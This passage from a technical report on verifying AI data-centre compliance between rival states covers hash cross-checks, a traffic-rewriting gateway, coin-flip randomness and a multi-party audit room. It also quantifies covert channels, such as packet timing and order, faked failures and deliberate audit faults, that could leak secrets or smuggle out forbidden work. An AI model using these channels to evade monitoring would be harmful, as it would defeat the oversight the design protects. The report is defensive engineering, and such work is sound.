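Once the message is stored as bits in the prover's memory, the prover can hold it until the hashes have been compared and release it only if they match. The cross-check then stops a false hash containing the key from leaving, instead of only detecting it afterward. The delay does little harm, since nobody needs the hashes urgently, and one second's worth at the rate above takes up only about 43 megabytes. N-Variant Systems, which Cankaya cites as a precedent, protects software from hackers in the same way. It runs several different versions of a program side by side and releases no output until their results agree.

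| How the verifier's device might leak | Splitter and recomputed hash | Prover's re-sending stage |
|---|---|---|
| False bits in the message | Reveals the leak after the message has gone | Prevents it, if the stage waits for the comparison |
| Extra wavelength, polarisation or phase | Usually misses it | Prevents it, because only bits pass |
| Gaps between messages | May record them without showing that they mean anything | Prevents it by sending on a fixed schedule |
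| Order of messages | Reveals it, if the rules fix the order | Prevents it, if the stage enforces the order |
| Deliberate faults | Reveals the fault | Stops the false message, but its absence can still carry a bit |

The stage introduces a new risk that the prover could change a message when re-sending it. To detect this, Cankaya proposes another splitter after the prover's laser. It returns a copy to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with the message it sent. Isolators can keep this return fibre one-way.

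Like the prover's splitter in the cross-check, this one only reveals interference after the event. That matters much less to the verifier than to the prover, because detection is usually enough to protect accuracy, while secrecy requires prevention. A stolen key can't be made secret again, but a falsified hash does no lasting damage if the verifier discovers it, because the verifier can then reject the record and demand an explanation.

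However, the alarm has to reach the verifier, and the device can only send it through the prover's stage. Cankaya has not yet determined what alarm channel would be secure enough between two states. His system uses digitally signed hashes, which would help because the verifier's staff at home could recognise an altered one. He suggests that the device might also sign running summaries of all earlier hashes, which would expose any that the prover had dropped.

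But signatures could themselves leak information. The prover can check a signature but can't recompute it, because only the device has the secret key. Many signature methods use a random number, and a dishonest device could choose that number to hide bits in the signature. The two sides would need a method that allows exactly one valid signature for each message.

A stage that can hold messages can also stop them from being delivered. If the prover's copy of the traffic is missing even one packet, a correct hash will not match and the stage will block it. The resulting gap in the verifier's records will look just like obstruction, so the parties need a rule for such cases before they switch the system on.

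### What both sides must trust besides the glass

Cankaya claims that no digital part of the system needs the trust of both sides, only analog parts that both can inspect. This is true of the chips in the three circuits, but it doesn't mean that the glass is the only thing both sides need to worry about.

Each side still depends heavily on its own electronics. If the verifier's agents had corrupted the prover's re-sending stage, that stage could pass on hidden signals from the verifier's device, and no splitter would reliably show this. The stage has to come from a supply chain that the prover trusts, which is difficult for the complex signal processors in fast receivers. It is much easier for the hash link, which carries only about 0.34 gigabits a second at 1.3 million hashes a second, so a detector, an amplifier and a simple threshold circuit are probably enough.

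Both sides also have to trust the wiring. Even a perfect splitter is useless if it is on the wrong fibre or a second fibre bypasses it. The verifier could defeat the arrangement with a hidden branch ahead of the prover's re-sending stage, and the prover could alter messages beyond the last splitter, where the verifier's device can no longer detect the change. Cankaya assumes the cables are continuously monitored, but leaves open how to install the devices securely. He also asks where the verifier's end of the link should be, and whether it would be better to put a device representing the verifier close to the prover's building or inside it.

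The verifier's device needs electricity, and the obvious supplier is the prover, who could switch it off at will. The prover might also disturb the device's calculations with brief drops in voltage, or learn something about its secret key from the current it draws. A dishonest device could send signals to the verifier by varying its power consumption, if the verifier had a way to measure this from outside. Cankaya lists the power supply as an open question for both the monitoring devices and the facility that examines records.

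Unexpected wavelengths remain a concern wherever light passes straight through the glass, as it does on the input link. A fused splitter divides light differently at different wavelengths, so a signal far from the intended wavelength might largely miss the prover's branch. Isolators also work less well at such wavelengths. The prover could add filters, or a re-sending stage for incoming challenges as well.

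The verifier has a similar worry about the prover's laser on the output link. The returned copy shows that the 256 bits are correct, but the prover could add a second signal, in the light or its timing, for an accomplice further along the fibre. If the re-sending stage were secretly connected to the monitored computers, the prover could use the hash link to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. To prevent this, either the verifier's device must check the light and its timing as well as the bits, or the re-sending stage must be placed where it can receive nothing from those computers except the hashes.

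None of these circuits affects signals that bypass the fibre, such as radio, sound and currents in the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors and jamming for these.

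## A gateway that records a fingerprint of all traffic

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for the device that would produce the hashes. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every link between a monitored cluster and the outside world and record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves by wire. It combines a *network tap*, which copies or intercepts the traffic on a link, with an *active warden*, which rewrites and re-times the traffic to remove hidden messages. So far, the device has been designed and simulated but not built.

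The design includes a warden because the prover may hide messages in its own traffic. For example, the prover could run a forbidden model and smuggle the answers out in the spare fields of ordinary packets. If the verifier challenged those packets, the prover could produce records of harmless customer chats, and the hashes would match. Cankaya and colleagues compare the problem to an insider threat because the aim is to stop the prover from communicating secretly with its own machines.

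### Where the gateway sits and what it rewrites

A customer's request normally reaches the data centre encrypted. A machine near the entrance decrypts it and passes it through the internal network to a server, and the answer takes the same route back. The gateway would sit just inside the point of decryption, where the traffic is readable.

If the internal links are also encrypted, the gateway hashes the encrypted traffic, and the prover keeps the keys so that auditors can decrypt it later. A prover who chose the keys freely could hide messages in them, because keys look random, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that both sides generate the keys together. Traffic inside a trusted execution environment is harder to handle because the operator never has the keys. Cankaya expects such traffic to become more common on Nvidia's hardware, though most frontier AI computing still runs on unencrypted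 internal networks.

Each packet has a payload, such as a piece of an answer, and headers that tell the network how to deliver it. The sender can choose some header fields freely. For example, a customer's computer picks a port number for each connection so that replies reach the right program. An accomplice outside could pick port 5000 or 5001 to send the cluster one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. When the data centre opens a connection, it typically picks from 28,232 port numbers, so each connection can carry almost 15 bits out.

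The warden overwrites these fields. It can set padding to zeros, but it replaces fields that have to be unpredictable with new random values. For example, TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point. An outsider who could guess that starting point might be able to inject false data or take over the connection.

The warden also has to store each replacement, or replies won't match their connections. If it changes port 5001 to 47210, it must change 47210 back to 5001 in every reply. If a computer starts counting at 1,000 and the warden substitutes 7,500, the warden adds 6,500 to every later number in that direction and subtracts 6,500 from the acknowledgements coming back. Storing the replacements takes about 200 bytes per connection.

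Engineers have built active wardens. The most advanced one that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch from Rice University, which can track 200,000 connections at once. But all of these devices were designed to be run by one trusted party. In a data centre shared by two rivals, whoever picked the random values could use them to send messages.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

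A *coin-flip protocol* solves this problem. Each side installs its own number generator, and the two generators produce every random value together. For a four-bit field, suppose the prover's generator picks 1011 and the verifier's picks 0110. Each generator sends the other a hash of its string. They reveal the strings only after both hashes have arrived, and check each string against its hash. They then combine the strings with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

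| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Prover's string | 1011 |
| Verifier's string | 0110 |
| Result, which the warden writes into the field | 1101 |

Suppose the prover wants the field to read 0001 as a signal to an accomplice. It would have to contribute 0111, because 0111 XOR 0110 is 0001. But it had to commit to a string before it saw the verifier's 0110, and it can't switch afterwards. Whatever string the prover commits to, each of the verifier's 16 possible strings gives a different result. If the verifier picks at random, all 16 results are equally likely, so the prover has a 1 in 16 chance of getting 0001. The verifier can't hide a message either, for the same reason, so the result is random as long as at least one side picks its string at random.

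Because four bits are easy to guess, each side has to salt its string before hashing it or commit to a long list of values at once. The protocol also needs a rule against refusing to continue, since whoever reveals second already knows the result. If the prover could cancel and restart without penalty, it would get 0001 after about 16 attempts on average.

The generators produce values in advance and queue them, so packets don't have to wait. The warden must use the values in order, since even a choice between the next two could carry a message. Both sides know which value comes next and watch the warden's output through splitters, so either would notice a wrong value and neither has to trust the warden.

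However, the verifier's generator inside the building has the values before the warden uses them, and they would help someone hijack the prover's connections. The prover is protected because the generator has no way to send them out. The verifier's staff at home might know that their own string was 0110, but they can't infer anything about the result without the prover's string.

### Timing, order and faked failures

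The time at which a packet leaves can also carry a message. The gateway therefore holds packets briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, then releases them on a fixed schedule at the full speed of the link. The delay is small, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

This removes the gaps between packets, but the prover can still vary the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window. On a link of 100 gigabits a second, a window has room for 125 million bytes, or 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. The count can carry up to log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits, per window, which is 1,900 bits a second. Copying a terabyte of weights at this rate would take more than 130 years. But text is much more compact, and at 16 bits per token the prover could send out about ten million tokens a day.

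The order of the packets can carry far more information than their number. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in 3.6 million orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits, which is more than the packet count of the whole window can carry. Cankaya and colleagues would close both channels by fixing the number of packets per connection in each window and having the warden put the connections in a set order. A quiet connection would presumably need dummy packets to meet its quota. The prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which carries much less information.

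The prover could also send hidden information by cutting answers short and blaming hardware faults. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have 96 failures a day. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the choice of where to stop carries log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits. With one shortened answer per failure, the prover could send about 1,250 bits a day, enough for about 80 tokens of text or 1,250 yes-or-no answers.

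Auditors could detect a prover that faked many more failures by looking for unusual failure rates in the hashed records. But the estimate covers only hardware faults during training, and the prover could also blame software. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the warden could mask the signal by adding fake failures of its own, though this would spoil some customers' answers.

The warden does not alter the payload, so messages hidden in the wording of the model's answers pass through. This is by far the largest remaining channel, and closing it depends on re-running the computation, which a later section covers.

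### Hashing and storing the traffic

The verifier supplies the hash processor, which ignores the headers and hashes the payloads in groups, for example 150 Ethernet frames at a time (a frame is a packet as it travels over a local network). The hashes leave on their own fibre and pass through the cross-check and re-sending stage described in the previous section. Both sides store them.

The parties have to agree on the size of the groups in advance. One hash per frame would let auditors check a single token at a time but would leave an enormous number of hashes to store. Storing one hash per month would take almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computing.

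Hashing the traffic needs little hardware. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with each token wrapped in 200 bytes of formatting. That produces 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) of traffic a second. They estimate that twelve hashing circuits could process 410 gigabits a second using about 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000.

Real traffic would include much more than answers, such as file transfers and remote maintenance, so Cankaya priced taps for a 200,000-GPU data centre with 100 times the expected answer traffic. The taps would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, and would cost $885,000 for parts alone. That is roughly 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size. Guarding the installation would cost extra.

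The prover also has to store all the traffic. For a year of answers from 100,000 GPUs, the calculation is:

200 million tokens a second × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes

This is 1,260 petabytes, which would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At €500 each, the drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. This doesn't include servers, electricity or backups. A prover that fails a check whenever it loses a record would probably want at least two copies.

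However, most of those bytes are formatting. If the prover stored only the tokens, at four bytes each, and rebuilt the formatting when needed, a year of traffic would take up about 25 petabytes. The verifier would need 200 petabytes a year to store a separate 32-byte hash of every frame, but only about 1.3 petabytes if each hash covered 150 frames.

### Guessing the text behind a hash

Grouping also protects the prover from the guessing attack described in the previous section. If every hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier would need to try only about 200,000 possibilities, the size of a typical model's vocabulary.

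With *n* tokens per hash there are 200,000^*n* possible sequences. The attacker's chip that Cankaya and colleagues assume is as fast as those that mine Bitcoin and can test 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes a month. The longest sequence it could be sure to guess in a month follows from

200,000^*n* = 5.2 × 10²⁰, so *n* ≈ 3.9

A thousand such chips would raise this limit to only 4.5 tokens. But real text is much more predictable than random tokens. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, the limit for a single chip rises to almost seven, the figure given earlier.

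The proposed remedy is to put at least ten tokens in each wrapper. Customers would then see their answers appear ten tokens at a time. With 1,000 plausible tokens at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and the same chip would need about 160 million years to try them all. Ten tokens may be too few for formulaic text, such as standard contract clauses. If only ten tokens were plausible at each step, the chip could try every plausible 20-token sequence in a month. Hashing 100 or more frames together would make even formulaic text infeasible to guess.

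### The prover's manifest

A group of 150 frames rarely contains exactly one answer. Suppose the model gives one customer an answer of 120 tokens and the next customer an answer of 70, with one token per frame. The first hash covers the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. The prover therefore has to keep a table of which answers each hash covers. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover looks up the two prompts and answers and sends them to the audit facility, which rebuilds the 150 frames and hashes them again.

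The rebuilt payloads must match the originals bit for bit and be split into the same frames, but ordinary networking software may split the same data differently each time. Cankaya says the prover must therefore either store the exact stream or use special networking software that always splits the data the same way.

The verifier sees only a list of hashes and can't tell a chat from a file download. Without further information, it would have to challenge long stretches of hashes to be sure of getting whole files. Cankaya therefore lets the prover supply a *manifest*, a record of what each stretch of hashes contains. A public version might only label one range of hashes as an answer to a prompt and another as a file download. A private version for the audit facility would add details such as the tokens and some of the model's internal values.

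The verifier does not have to trust the manifest, because its own processor recorded the hashes before the prover had to explain them. If the prover labels a forbidden computation as a file download and the verifier challenges that stretch of traffic, the prover must produce data that matches the hash, and the audit will show that the data is not a file. If the verifier challenged only stretches labelled as answers, the prover could hide forbidden computations under other labels, so part of the sample should ignore the labels. The prover should also have to submit the manifest before it learns which hashes the verifier will challenge.

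### Why training is harder to monitor

Running a model to answer customers, known as *inference*, produces little traffic at the edge of a cluster. Cankaya suggests drawing the monitored perimeter around each pod, a group of a few hundred accelerators. A large model may be spread over many chips that constantly exchange data, but this exchange stays inside the pod, so the gateway handles mainly prompts, answers, files and instructions.

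In training, tens or even hundreds of pods may work on one model, and they must keep combining their gradients, the corrections each pod calculates for the model's weights. The perimeter must then enclose the whole training cluster, or the verifier must tap the links between pods. A single perimeter is simpler, but unless the prover had also committed to intermediate versions of the model, auditors could check its output only by repeating much of the training.

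| | Inference, tapped at the edge | Training, tapped between pods |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic for a unit of 256 GPUs | about 0.77 gigabits a second | up to 204,800 gigabits a second |
| Type of tap | active gateway that rewrites and delays packets | passive splitter that leaves the traffic alone |
| Share of traffic recorded | all | a random sample, for example 0.01% |
| Cost of parts, as a share of the data centre | about 0.01% | about 0.2% to 1.5% |

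The figures come from Cankaya, and the traffic figure for training is the full capacity of the links. Nobody could store that much data, and training would suffer if a warden delayed it. Cankaya would therefore put a splitter on every link between pods and send the copies to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recording device. For a 256-GPU unit worth about $12 million, this would cost around $25,000.

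Even a small captured piece of a gradient is practically unique, because the gradient depends on the model, the training data and the stage of training. Auditors can repeat the declared training step and check whether they get the same numbers. The prover would have to label each transfer with its job and step so that the auditors know which step to repeat.

The splitters may not work on the fastest links. Today's 400-gigabit links send about 53 billion symbols a second on each channel, and newer ones send 112 billion. At the higher rate, the best simple receiver that Cankaya found needs about a third of a milliwatt of light. A splitter that diverts a tenth of a typical laser's light would supply only 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts, so the tap would need an amplifier or a more sensitive detector.

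Losing even a little light can also cause failures on the main link. Data from Meta's data centres show that some links already receive much less light than others. Cankaya expects that diverting a tenth of the light from every link would measurably increase failures, and even a brief interruption can disrupt an entire training job. Diverting a twentieth would leave more light on the main link, but the monitoring device would receive half as much.

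Other links can't be split at all. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in one rack with copper cables and plans racks of 576. Cankaya warned in April 2026 that one of the larger racks could pretrain a model that would count as frontier at that time. The verifier would need help from the makers of the switches or signal boosters to tap the copper, and at least a year before production could start. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, linked by optics that leave little light to spare. A whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without crossing a tap on the links between pods.

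A possible compromise is to train in loosely connected islands. Each island would have its own perimeter and exchange updates with the others only occasionally, through a tap. Methods such as DiLoCo make this technically plausible, because each group of machines trains alone for many steps and then shares only the accumulated changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that an improved version, combined with compression, needs about 100 times less bandwidth than simple data-parallel training.

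That reduction, applied to the full capacity in the table, would leave about 2,000 gigabits a second for each 256-GPU unit. A few FPGAs could hash this much, but storing it would take around 22 petabytes a day, so the prover would have to recreate the data on demand or use islands that communicate even less. If the islands are in different data centres, the cables between them also need protection. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya calls this a tricky edge case because the bandwidth is extreme and the links are hard to secure.

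An agreement could also ban training in certain clusters and enforce the ban by limiting the bandwidth between servers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, describes a prototype on AI GPUs that allows inference while blocking large training runs. The prototype withstood basic attempts to get around the limit, including DiLoCo. This is encouraging because methods like DiLoCo, which would make islands practical, are also an obvious way to evade such a limit.

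### What engineers have tested

The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, about 1/8,000 of the 320 gigabits a second in their example. It can test the logic of the protocol but not the optics, electronics or resistance to attack.

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes tests of the hashing step on its own. One machine sent packets over a 400-gigabit link, and a server with 32 processor cores tried to hash them as they arrived. All three families of hash algorithm kept up with packets of 9,000 bytes. Two kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes, though they used most of the server's capacity, and none kept up with packets of 512 bytes or less. A programmable network card, which would be much more compact, levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second because every packet had to pass through the card's memory twice.

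These results show that ordinary servers can hash traffic on fast links, but they apply less well to the gateway, whose example traffic consists of 200-byte packets, well within the range where the server fell behind. Packing more tokens into each packet would help.

The two faster families, SipHash and AES-GMAC, also depend on a secret key. In the gateway design, the prover would need this key too, because it has to recalculate every hash to make sure that the device leaks nothing. That would remove a possible advantage Amodo Design sees in using a secret key, which is that only the verifier's hardware could produce a valid hash. Neither family is designed to stop someone who knows the key from finding two records with the same hash, and a prover who found such a pair could swap one record for the other. The third algorithm, BLAKE3, works without a secret key, but it was the slowest.

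Amodo Design concludes that servers are probably too bulky for some verification plans, which might involve more than 10,000 links, and that these plans will need FPGAs or custom chips. The firm planned to build an FPGA prototype next. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from summer 2026, reports that the firm was building a pilot system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs, to check computations by repeating them. The start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects could provide useful evidence about parts of the gateway, but neither tests the complete device.

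The warden is less developed. Cankaya reports that nobody has yet built one directly into the circuits of an FPGA, an approach he would prefer to reprogramming a commercial switch. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a large data centre might divide the warden's work among many software packet processors, perhaps one per pod. This would be easier to scale, but it would bring back the software that Cankaya wants to keep out of the monitoring devices. The team estimates that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months using one AI server, one FPGA gateway and one server for checking.

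A working gateway would also have to be very reliable, because the cluster can't serve customers when its only connection is down. Cankaya estimates that a single 256-GPU unit brings in about $100,000 of revenue a day. The prover would need splitters on both sides of the gateway to check that the verifier's equipment wasn't altering its traffic.

### Hidden work inside the perimeter

The design depends on the gateway being the only way for traffic to leave, and Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical monitoring to ensure this.

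The gateway also does not limit what comes in, so an accomplice posing as a customer could send the cluster instructions hidden in prompts, images or other uploads. Cankaya acknowledges that the gateway can't stop the cluster from following them. The gateway can only make it hard to get the results out. The warden might one day rephrase prompts or add faint noise to images, but this could make the service worse, and nobody has worked out how to do it for this purpose.

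Outgoing traffic has to be explainable from the incoming traffic and the cluster's declared work. Temperature readings, fan speeds and precise timestamps can't be explained this way, so the prover could hide messages in them. The warden does not alter these values because they are part of the payload. The parties would have to agree on rules for rounding them or limiting how often the cluster reports them, and auditors could check the hashed records for violations.

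Cankaya guesses that with strict rules of this kind, about 100 bits a second could still leak out of a 100,000-GPU cluster. He had no data on the mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre, and he calls that mix the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps are enough. Secretly exporting even 0.01% of the cluster's output would take at least 160,000 bits a second, so if his guess is roughly right, the gateway would prevent a hidden commercial service or the removal of a large model. But 100 bits a second is about half a million tokens a day, more than enough for a covert research project that only needed to report its conclusions.

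## An audit room with separate computers for each party

A list of hashes can't show whether the prover broke a rule. Checking that requires reading the records behind the hashes, which the prover won't let the verifier's staff do. Cankaya proposes an audit room, not yet built, inside the prover's data centre. Computers there would read the records, and the room would release only their verdicts.

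The audit room would hold at least three small clusters of computers. The prover, the verifier and a third party each rely on a different one. Each cluster has its own hardware, software and supply chain, and is air-gapped, connected only to the monitored fibres. Splitters copy every input to all the clusters, so the prover can't show one record to its own cluster and a different one to the verifier's. The clusters compare their results before anything leaves the room, and both sides receive a copy of whatever leaves.

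Leaks matter more in the audit room than at the gateway. The gateway is only meant to make large-scale cheating useless, so a leak of a hundred bits a second from the prover's servers might be tolerable there. In the audit room, programmable computers built by the verifier read the prover's model weights, training data and customer messages, and Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. But the room examines only a small sample of the records and doesn't have to work fast, so it might fit into three server racks, which guards can watch far more closely than a whole data centre.

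In Cankaya's main design, every data centre has its own room, and no confidential data leaves the building, even encrypted. But each extra room is another place where information can leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, though the prover would have to move its secrets between buildings, and Cankaya asks what transfer protocol the authorities would accept. In either case, the verifier, like the warhead inspectors, probably couldn't take its machines away afterwards to inspect them.

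### From challenge to verdict

Suppose the verifier challenges a hash that covers a chatbot's answer to one customer. The challenge enters the room over the one-way input link. The prover then supplies the hashed traffic, the matching manifest entries, and the settings needed to repeat the computation.

In each cluster, the trusted computing base hashes the traffic again and compares the result with the challenged hash. It then rebuilds the prompt and the answer from the packets and checks that they fit the manifest. Next, the cluster reruns the declared model to see whether it gives the recorded answer (covered in the next section). Finally, screening software checks whether the model is on the approved list, whether the work was inference and not training, and whether the content breaks any rule.

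If the three verdicts match, the message goes out through the prover's re-sending stage. When nothing is wrong, the message only needs to repeat the challenged hash. If the clusters find a violation, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. Such short messages leave very little room for hidden information.

The process can also end early in three ways:

- The prover can't produce the record, or the record doesn't match its hash. The prover has then failed the challenge outright.
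- The repeated computation gives a different answer from the recorded one. The prover may have given false settings or misdescribed the work, but a technical fault could have the same effect, so the parties have to investigate.
- The clusters reach different verdicts. No verdict leaves the room, and the disagreement itself starts an investigation.

A cheating prover would have no excuse for a missing record, so it would do better to commit to a record that looks complete but doesn't reproduce, and then blame the software.

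### Who can block a verdict and who can forge one

Cankaya requires all the clusters to agree before anything leaves the room. Nobody can forge a verdict without corrupting another party's computers, because a false pass would need the verifier's cluster to agree and a false accusation would need the prover's. Collusion between two parties doesn't help them, since the remaining cluster must still agree.

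The drawback is that any party can block any verdict. A guilty prover can program its own cluster to output a pass every time, so the room would release only a disagreement, never a finding of guilt against it. In practice, the verifier therefore receives either a pass or no verdict, and the room deters cheating only if a missing verdict has consequences.

Under majority voting, two matching verdicts out of three would decide each audit, so any two clusters could block or forge a result, though no single cluster could. If the prover won over the third party, they could hide every violation, and the outvoted cluster would have no way to send a protest out of the room. If the verifier won over the third party, they could accuse the prover falsely. They could also use the verdicts as a code, with a pass for 0 and a violation for 1. At 300 audits a day, they could send a 256-bit encryption key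 out of the room within a day. The prover would notice that half its records had failed, but only after the key had been sent.

| | All three must agree | Two out of three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster acting alone | can block a verdict but can't forge one | can do neither |
| Prover and third party colluding | can only block | can hide a violation |
| Verifier and third party colluding | can only block | can accuse falsely and send out secrets |
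| Each cluster fails on 1 audit in 10,000 | about 3 verdicts in 10,000 go missing | about 3 in 100 million go missing |

Majority voting is more reliable, as the last row shows, but it couldn't really bind the prover, which owns the re-sending stage and can hold back a message whatever the vote. Secrecy depends on the prover's ability to stop a bad message, so unanimity looks like the better rule for releasing verdicts.

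Requiring unanimity would protect both sides with only two clusters. A third makes forgery harder, because a prover seeking a false pass would have to corrupt two foreign clusters with the same record. If two clusters agree and one doesn't, investigators also get a hint about where to look first. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for recording network traffic, with three separately sourced systems that alert everyone when their hashes differ. However, the hint is of little use if the third party is secretly allied with one side. The prover also has to let another outsider's computer read its secrets.

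### Flaws that the clusters must not share

The prover decides what its records contain, so it could write one that exploits a bug in the software that unpacks them. If the verifier's and the third party's clusters both had that bug, a single record could take over both and make them report a false pass. The prover's own cluster would report the same result, and the room would release it as unanimous.

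Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *N-Variant Systems*, showed how to make such an attack much harder. Their system compares versions of a program that differ in ways chosen to defeat particular attacks. In one example, two variants use separate sets of memory addresses, so no address is valid in both. An attack that relies on a fixed address might work on one variant, but it causes an error in the other. The monitor detects the error before the system returns any output. The attacker can know exactly how the variants differ and still fail, as long as no single input can compromise both unnoticed.

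More computers alone don't give this protection. Cox and colleagues describe an older commercial machine with three identical processors and a majority vote. It could survive a hardware fault, but a software attack would have affected all three processors in the same way. Hiring separate teams to write the software helps, though in experiments independent teams sometimes made the same mistakes. Cankaya therefore wants the clusters to share as little code and hardware design as possible. Unlike Cox and colleagues, he doesn't engineer the differences to defeat particular attacks, so his room has no comparable guarantee.

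Systems that differ too much may also disagree when nothing is wrong. One earlier project sent every request to two different web servers and compared only the status codes of their replies, so it would have missed an attack that changed the page itself. A later project compared the pages, but honest servers often produce slightly different ones, so its designers had to develop an algorithm to decide which differences were suspicious. Cankaya avoids this problem by keeping the verdicts so short that honest clusters should produce exactly the same bits.

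A second precedent, TrustGuard, holds back output with much less duplicated hardware. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a small chip, called the Sentry, that sits between an untrusted computer and the outside world. The computer sends the Sentry a record of each instruction and its result. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic, uses cryptographic codes to check that nobody has altered the memory, and keeps any output in a buffer until it has checked everything the output depends on. In simulations, this slowed the computer by less than 15%.

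The Sentry can be simple because checking a computation takes less hardware than organising one. According to Cankaya, a prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for formal verification. But TrustGuard relies on a single Sentry, which two rival states would both have to trust. Cankaya wants to avoid this, so his design replaces the Sentry with a comparison between clusters, each trusted by only one state. The Sentry also checks only whether the computer ran the approved software correctly, not whether that software is any good.

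### Leaking secrets by failing on purpose

Zhang and colleagues state that TrustGuard does not protect against leaks of information that an observer can infer from the system's failures. These leaks may be the hardest to stop in the audit room.

Cryptographers have known about the problem for decades. Designers of smart cards used to recommend that a card check its result before sending it, so that an attacker who disturbed the calculation would never see a faulty answer. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, described an attack in which the attacker needs to know only whether the card answered correctly. In a simplified example, the calculation uses a certain memory cell only when the next bit of the secret key is 1, and the attacker disturbs that cell. If the card still gives the right answer, the bit is 0, and if it refuses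 to answer, the bit is 1. Gierlichs, Schmidt and Tunstall, in *Infective Computation and Dummy Rounds*, found the same weakness in any check that compares two copies of a result, because the outcome reveals whether the fault had an effect.

The attack is easier in the audit room because the verifier's cluster already holds the secret and can deliberately output a wrong verdict. The comparison then fails, and the verifier's staff notice that a verdict is missing. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate, above which suspicion arises.

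One bit per fault is too low, because the cluster can also choose which audit fails. By this report's own calculation, five faults placed freely among 10,000 audits can form

10,000 choose 5 ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁷

different patterns, and log₂ of that number is about 60 bits. Each fault therefore carries about 12 bits. Five such batches would be enough to leak a 256-bit key, with only 25 faults in 50,000 audits.

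The table extends the calculation to a year with 300 audits a day, or 109,500 in total. The last column assumes that the room combines each day's verdicts into a single message, so a fault reveals only the day it happened.

| Deliberate faults in a year | At one bit per fault | If the verifier sees which audit failed | If the verifier sees only the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 17 bits | 9 bits |
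| 5 | 5 bits | 77 bits | 36 bits |
| 8 | 8 bits | 119 bits | 53 bits |
| 19 | 19 bits | 261 bits | 104 bits |

Nineteen faults in a year could reveal the whole key. To keep at least 128 bits unknown, which is still too many to guess, the prover can accept no more than eight unexplained faults, or about one in 14,000 audits. This limit can't reset each year, because the verifier keeps the bits it already has. It has to last for as long as a stolen encrypted copy of the weights would be worth decrypting. More audits reduce the number of faults needed to reveal the whole key. At a million audits a day, ten faults in a year would be enough.

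Even without sabotage, the room might easily exceed this budget. If each cluster failed on one audit in 10,000, about 33 verdicts would go missing every year. The obvious remedy is to repeat a failed audit before reporting anything. If the faults were random, a second failure in the same audit would happen about once a century, so a repeated disagreement would point to a software bug or sabotage. The room would have to send its results on a fixed schedule so that a delay didn't reveal the repeat.

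Combining verdicts by day also helps, but the verifier then can't tell which record needs a closer look. If the verifier and the third party collude, their clusters can take turns failing, so a single budget has to cover faults across all clusters. Cankaya leaves open what leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable, if any.

The prover could also use faults. It could disturb the power supply of the verifier's cluster at the right moments and watch which verdicts failed. This might reveal something about the key that signs them, much as in the attack by Yen and Joye.

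### A data centre that both sides verify

Harack and colleagues would instead examine the records in a data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard together, preferably in a neutral country. The prover sends its records there in encrypted form, and the computers check them against the earlier hashes and test whether they comply with the rules. Nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines on its own, in case somebody attacks the building. Like the audit room, this facility is only a proposal.

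Both sides would have to trust the same computers. The plan uses confidential computing, which relies on the trusted execution environments already in some AI chips to hide each side's data from the other. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia didn't design this feature on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They propose joint inspections and constant monitoring to compensate, but these can't rule out a flaw that one side's intelligence service has found and kept secret. Both sides would also depend on the host country, which could seize the building. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they know of no published solution to the security problems that is strong enough.

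The audit room needs no shared processor or neutral host, and it lets the prover keep its data on its own premises. But the verifier has to leave its computers in the prover's building, where the prover can obstruct them.

The verifier can keep its tests secret in the neutral data centre, which would be hard to do in the audit room. Harack and colleagues consider secrecy necessary for at least part of the test material, since a prover who knows the tests can prepare for them. All clusters in Cankaya's room receive the same inputs, including the screening software, so the prover's engineers can study that software and practise against it.

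Besides checking records at a neutral site, the parties could train or run models there, and those models would never have to leave the building for verification. A state that abandoned the agreement would lose the computers it had placed abroad. The prospect of that loss would somewhat restrain a state that is preparing to leave, which the threat of detection hardly does.

### Software that judges content

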